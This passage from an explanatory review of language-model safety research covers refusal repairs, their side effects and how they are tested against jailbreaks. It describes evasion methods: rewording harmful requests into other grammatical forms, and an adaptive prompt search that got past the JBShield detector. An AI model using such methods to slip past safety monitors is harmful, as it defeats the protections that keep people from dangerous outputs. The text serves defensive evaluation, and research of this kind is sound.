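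Sentence form can also make a model miss harmful requests. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms and tested 16 models. They measured the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. The most effective form raised this share by 15 to 71 percentage points compared with commands, depending on the model.

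One study found a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma-2-2B that responds to commands. Strengthening it made the model refuse all 97 of the reworded harmful requests it had previously answered. Strengthening random features to the same level made it refuse only 18% of them on average. But strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse 49% to 66% of the harmless prompts it had answered, depending on their form. These prompts resembled harmful ones, so the rate for everyday requests is probably lower.

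A repair that relied on this feature could therefore stop many harmful requests without improving the model's ability to recognise harm. Paraphrases may not expose the problem, since they can keep the original grammatical form. A test should include commands, questions and statements among both the harmful and the harmless prompts.

### Side effects on other kinds of refusal

Changing how a model responds to one kind of harmful request can affect its responses to others. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, studied five categories of refusal, including copyright, deception and sexual content. They found a two-dimensional subspace for each category, deleted it from the activations, and measured the effect on all five. They used the log-probability of the label "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY" as their measure. The table gives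 the average absolute change.

| Model | Same category | Other categories | After deleting a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

Deleting one category's subspace changed the other categories 91% to 96% as much as it changed that category. The effect was sometimes one-sided. In Gemma-2-9B, deleting the subspace for deception strongly affected sexual content, but deleting the subspace for sexual content had little effect on deception.

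The direction of the effect also depended on which subspace was deleted. With prompts from published benchmarks, deleting Gemma's subspace for sexual content made refusal less likely in all eight categories tested, by 3.7 to 4.2 points on the log scale. Deleting the subspace for hate and harassment made refusal slightly more likely in all eight.

Part of this spillover probably comes from how the researchers found the subspaces. In every category, they compared the model's activations when it was instructed to comply and when it was instructed to follow safety policies. The subspaces may largely represent this shared contrast, and the researchers did not remove the shared part before the deletions. The experiment shows that these deletions are not selective, but a more selective intervention may still be possible.

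A larger subspace was less selective. In a test at one layer of Gemma, increasing the subspace from two dimensions to three barely changed the effect on the same category (4.3 and 4.2) but raised the effect on the others from 3.8 to 5.1. A single dimension was more selective but weaker, with an effect of 2.1 on the same category and 1.2 on the others.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that side effects depend on how much two subspaces overlap and how closely the deleted one aligns with the model's general decision to refuse. Overlap predicted side effects only weakly (rank correlation 0.24). Closer alignment went with larger side effects in the main results, but several of the bigger models in an appendix showed the opposite. Developers therefore have to measure side effects directly.

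The researchers repeated the analysis for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. However, they compared sycophancy only across topics, such as history and mathematics, so their results do not show whether changing refusal also makes a model more sycophantic.

### Known jailbreaks after a repair

A model can keep refusing plain harmful requests while becoming easier to jailbreak. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé III, 2026) studied steering meant to reduce over-refusal, which a developer might add after a repair makes a model refuse too much. It tested whether the steered model kept its general abilities, still refused plain harmful requests, and still refused the same requests under a jailbreak.

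One study tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, using examples or constraints meant to preserve refusals of harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, 97% of responses to plain harmful requests were safe before steering, and steering changed that share by −10 to +1 percentage points. Under jailbreaks, the share of safe responses fell from 55% to between 25% and 36%. Resistance to jailbreaks also fell in the other three models, though usually by less.

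Goyal and Daumé III suggest that jailbreaks make the activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones, so a vector that encourages answers to harmless requests also encourages answers to the attacks. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of activations in one model. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by intervening on those activations.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

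Testing a repair on a fixed set of jailbreaks doesn't show whether it withstands an attacker who knows how it works. This matters for activation-based repairs because an attacker with a copy of the model can search for prompts that avoid the signal the repair depends on.

The JBShield defence flags a prompt only if two internal signals, one for harmful content and one for jailbreak text, are both high. Its developers reported that no attacks succeeded in some settings, including a test in which the attack tried to weaken the defence. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built a stronger adaptive attack on Llama-3-8B, searching for prompts that both weakened refusal and avoided detection.

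The best version of the attack obtained harmful answers undetected by JBShield for 47 of 100 requests, or 53.4% of the 88 for which the search produced a candidate. It lowered the signal for harmful content and left the other signal high, which was enough because JBShield flags a prompt only when both are high. After the researchers recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples, the attack still succeeded 43.6% to 64.1% of the time. JBShield can also steer the model away from harmful answers, but with steering added the attack still succeeded in up to 38.0% of cases.

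Derya and Sunar then built a new detector that measures how closely activations align with the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens, giving 15 numbers per prompt. It flags a prompt if these numbers form a pattern that is unusual for ordinary requests, whether harmless or harmful. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, it caught all 164 prompts from the earlier adaptive attack. This was partly expected, because the researchers had designed the detector after studying how such prompts behave.

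A new attack designed with full knowledge of the detector is a better test. It succeeded on 7% of requests and needed about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. Most searches ran to the 600-step limit, while the successful ones took 181 steps on average, so raising the limit somewhat might not help the attacker much. A different kind of search could still help, and JBShield had also seemed secure in its developers' own tests.

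The detector also has weaknesses against ordinary attacks. It caught only 58% of prompts from one method that produces fluent text, while JBShield caught 77%. Derya and Sunar tested the detector on a single model, and they did not test it against attackers who can change the model's input vectors directly. They cite earlier work in which such attackers evaded similar detectors.

### A test plan for a claimed repair

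The following order puts the cheaper tests first. Each step includes a result that would count against the repair.

1. Run the unrepaired model on the original prompt several times and read the answers. If it usually refuses, there was little to repair.
2. Fix the repair's settings, then test it on failures that played no part in building or tuning it. A repair that works only on the old prompts has probably memorised them.
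3. Test paraphrases, translations and different grammatical forms of each harmful request, and report them separately from changes in spelling or punctuation. The repair is too narrow if the model still answers the reworded requests.
4. Test harmless prompts that share the request's words and others that share its form. The repair is too broad if refusals rise clearly in either group, or if the answers become evasive or unreadable.
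5. Measure general abilities with both multiple-choice questions and longer tasks. A clear drop means that the repair has damaged more than the failure.
6. Test other categories of refusal and related behaviours such as sycophancy. If they change as much as the target, the repair is not specific to it.
7. Compare the repair with simpler ones that stop the same share of harmful requests. A random direction is a suitable comparison for steering, and random heads for an edit like ASGuard. If the repair uses a detector, compare it with a fixed refusal message whenever the detector fires. If the simpler version has no more side effects, the work of locating the failure has not improved the repair.
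8. Test known jailbreaks of several kinds, including forced openings, before and after the repair. It has failed to generalise if only the original attack becomes less successful, and it has made the model less safe if other attacks become more successful.
9. Give outside testers full details of the repair and a stated search budget, and let them design attacks against it. If their success rate approaches that of the original attack, the repair protects only against attackers who do not know about it.
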